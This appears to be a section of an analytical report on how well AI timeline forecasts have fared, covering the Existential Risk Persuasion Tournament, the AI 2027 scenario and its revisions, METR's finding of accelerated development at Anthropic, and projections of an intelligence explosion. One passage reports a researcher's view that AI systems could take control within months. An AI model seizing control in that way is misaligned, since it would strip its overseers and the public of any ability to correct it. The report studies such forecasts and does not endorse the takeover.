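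Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI. They were able to assign a single date for human-level AI to each of 95 predictions, and left out the rest. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and dates then still in the future followed much the same pattern as those that had already passed without human-level AI.

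This is good evidence that many people who gave a date were not using much information about AI. It is weaker evidence about recent forecasts, many of which give dates much less than 15 years away and extend measured trends, such as benchmark scores, that commentators in 1970 did not have.

The record of AGI predictions also has a bias that scorers cannot correct. Until AGI exists, they can mark a date wrong only if it was too early. Suppose two people in 1990 predicted AGI, one for 2010 and the other for 2100, and it arrives in 2030. The first is wrong by 20 years and the second by 70, but in 2026 only the first error is visible. A long list of failed early predictions is therefore not evidence that forecasters in general expect AGI too soon.

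### Experts who expected too little

Some recent forecasts about narrower achievements can already be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes and many nearer-term events. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. In 2025 the institute published a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI progress being at least as fast as it turned out to be.

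| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

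Someone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve would have been wrong on all four questions for the same reason, so the four results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four separate failures would be. Experts did better than superforecasters on these four questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due. People who were good at short-range forecasting in general still underestimated AI progress.

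### AI 2027 and its revisions

Other forecasters expected too much, at least at first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. His reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he published in 2021, before ChatGPT. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander praises that forecast as nearly all correct and lists its misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda, which did not appear. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his assessment is not independent.

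In *AI 2027*, AI agents that write code begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. AI surpasses human ability in the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and give all later years a combined 70 per cent chance.

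In early 2026, the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, although many broader descriptions had held up. If the whole scenario ran at 65 per cent of its speed, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of early 2028. By early 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* had also reported that the forecasters thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

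AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt version of the team's earlier model, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press article, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly and said it felt somewhat more confident.

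In November 2026 METR reported on an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The forecast had been pushed back to 2031 on the assumption that AI would not speed up research much before it could fully automate coding. That assumption now seemed to underestimate AI.

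The project then reversed its revision. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that, if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Central or most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes the human level | mid-2027 |
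| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | May 2031 |
| Before November 2026 (Lifland) | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 |
| November 2026 (Lifland) | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Even so, the project's expectations moved several years in one direction and then several years in the other within about nineteen months. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but if a single report can move the median by three years, the next one might too. Readers should therefore treat any central date as the middle of a very wide range.

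METR's finding surprised many well-informed people. Kokotajlo had given the acceleration about a 4 per cent chance, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Kokotajlo's forecast was not necessarily a mistake. If 25 independent events each have a 4 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 64 per cent.

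METR's result is also limited evidence because it covers one company and about a year of data, and it measures progress on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish and that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the analysis. A doubled pace is also not necessarily self-sustaining, and in September Cunningham and colleagues still judged the feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

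The forecasts that have come due were wrong in both directions. The tournament's experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, the scenario overestimated it for 2025, and the model that corrected the scenario then underestimated it for 2026. Moving every date a few years earlier or later would therefore not be enough to fix the next forecast.

### What researchers expect to follow AGI

Far fewer people have forecast what will follow AGI than when it will arrive. The largest source is a series of AI Impacts surveys of people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

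AI Impacts gave some respondents a short argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. About half gave the argument at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct, and the rest thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The 2022 edition, with 738 respondents, has more detail on speed. It asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were:

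| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

So the typical respondent expected AI to transform technology eventually, but thought a sudden change after human-level AI was unlikely. These answers may understate the chance of an explosion. AI would probably take over AI research before it could do every other task, so part of any explosion could happen before the two years begin.

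Researchers' answers also change with the wording of the question. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks. Quoting only one of them makes the respondents' views seem more settled than they are.

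METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a smaller pilot study from 2025, focused directly on acceleration. It started from economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 per cent. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was nearly double the old one. Both groups would probably give higher figures today, although one company's benchmark scores cannot settle the question.

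If AI progress does triple by 2029, that single result will not show which group was better calibrated, because an event with an 8 per cent chance still happens about once in every twelve or thirteen cases. The result would favour the experts by a factor of 2.5, the ratio of their 20 per cent forecast to the superforecasters' 8 per cent. If the tripling does not happen, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.15, the ratio of 92 to 80.

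Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected AI systems with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. If they are right, outside forecasters will be working from older systems than those in use internally. METR's November report already shows this problem, because much of the acceleration it found was visible only in models that Anthropic had not released.

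Some people now make bold predictions that could soon be proved wrong. All the AI Futures forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That AI would presumably come after the AI researcher. If so, each forecaster must think there is at least a 35 per cent chance of getting from one to the other in less than about a year, which would be a very fast takeoff.

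The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and thinks that AI systems could take control within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and he worries that people are starting to expect superintelligence that year. By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether AI has taken over AI research. That will test the project's model, though mainly its prediction of when an intelligence explosion would start.

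### Whether a good record identifies the right forecaster

When experts disagree, readers may want to trust whoever has been right before, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made it possible to partly check who that was. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

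The follow-up found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due and their views on long-term risk, including extinction. The forecasters' records in the tournament therefore give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent.

This could mean that skill at short-range forecasting is useless for questions about extinction, but there is too little data to establish that. The questions that had come due covered only three years, and many had little to do with AI. The experts did better on the AI questions, which slightly favours the higher estimate. But someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win at mathematics could still be wrong that it will then kill everyone, because those claims depend on different facts.

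### A prominent warning without a probability

The most prominent recent statement on what would follow automated research is a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. The paper says that automating AI research "might soon trigger" an intelligence explosion and gives no probability, though news reports presented it as a warning that an explosion is coming. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, also notes that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain.

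The paper does contain two numerical projections. One extends METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, AI would automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The projection depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI could complete 16-hour tasks in September 2026, doubling every three months would bring it to tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, by June 2028. Doubling every seven months would bring it to only 128 hours, or about three working weeks, by the same date.

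The other projection concerns what happens after full automation, and uses the growth equation from earlier sections:

1. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.
2. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate for training efficiency.
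4. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth takes about five weeks.

This calculation's assumptions are unusually explicit, which makes it easy to check. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research staff would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's model duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. Halving both exponents would leave the returns to research unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. In two of the three fields, the 90 per cent interval for the returns includes values below 1.

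The projection also assumes that no bottleneck appears, but Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on bottlenecks as mixed or missing. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers can train AI on its own attempts where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but fields such as biology may need slow real-world experiments. There is no direct evidence on how much the length of training runs would hold back an explosion.

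*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more doubtful. It concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for forecasting the course of automated AI research. Chan and colleagues largely agree, since their first recommendation is that governments obtain better data from AI companies. They still think the possibility is serious enough to prepare for, a position that does not require a precise forecast.

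They also concede that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely enough to recognize, which would make their warning hard to score. Suppose AI completes five years of benchmark progress in eight months but becomes no better at running a company or designing a drug. Some of the paper's readers would say the warning had come true, and others would disagree. A forecaster who wanted a clear result would have to choose a measure, a threshold and a date in advance.

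### Agreement and calibration

No one has scored a forecast about a world with AGI. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Checking this requires many events, and AGI will arrive at most once. Good calibration on elections or benchmark scores does not show that a forecaster is well calibrated about AGI.

Agreement among experts cannot fill this gap. If 100 experts each give an explosion an 80 per cent chance and it does not happen, that counts as only one failure. Experts also read the same reports and watch the same benchmarks, so they tend to make the same mistakes, as they did about the Olympiad. The long list of names on the September paper is even weaker evidence of this kind, because people sign a joint paper only if they already agree with it. The list does show that some senior scientists at the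 companies that might cause an explosion are concerned about one.

It may also become impossible to test these forecasts. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but the group is campaigning for a slowdown. If governments or companies agree to one, results in 2027 can't show whether the dates were right. Chan and colleagues similarly urge governments to develop ways of constraining the explosion they warn about. If governments succeed, nobody will be able to tell whether the warning helped or was unnecessary.

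Some evidence will arrive sooner. Suppose one model of AI progress had given a 40 per cent chance to the acceleration that METR found, and another had given it 4 per cent. If METR is right, the result favours the first model by a factor of ten. But models with different forecasts for the run-up to AGI may have the same forecasts for what comes afterwards, or may differ there for unrelated reasons, such as their assumptions about how much full AGI would depend on large experiments. On those points, a correct forecast for 2026 isn't evidence for either model.
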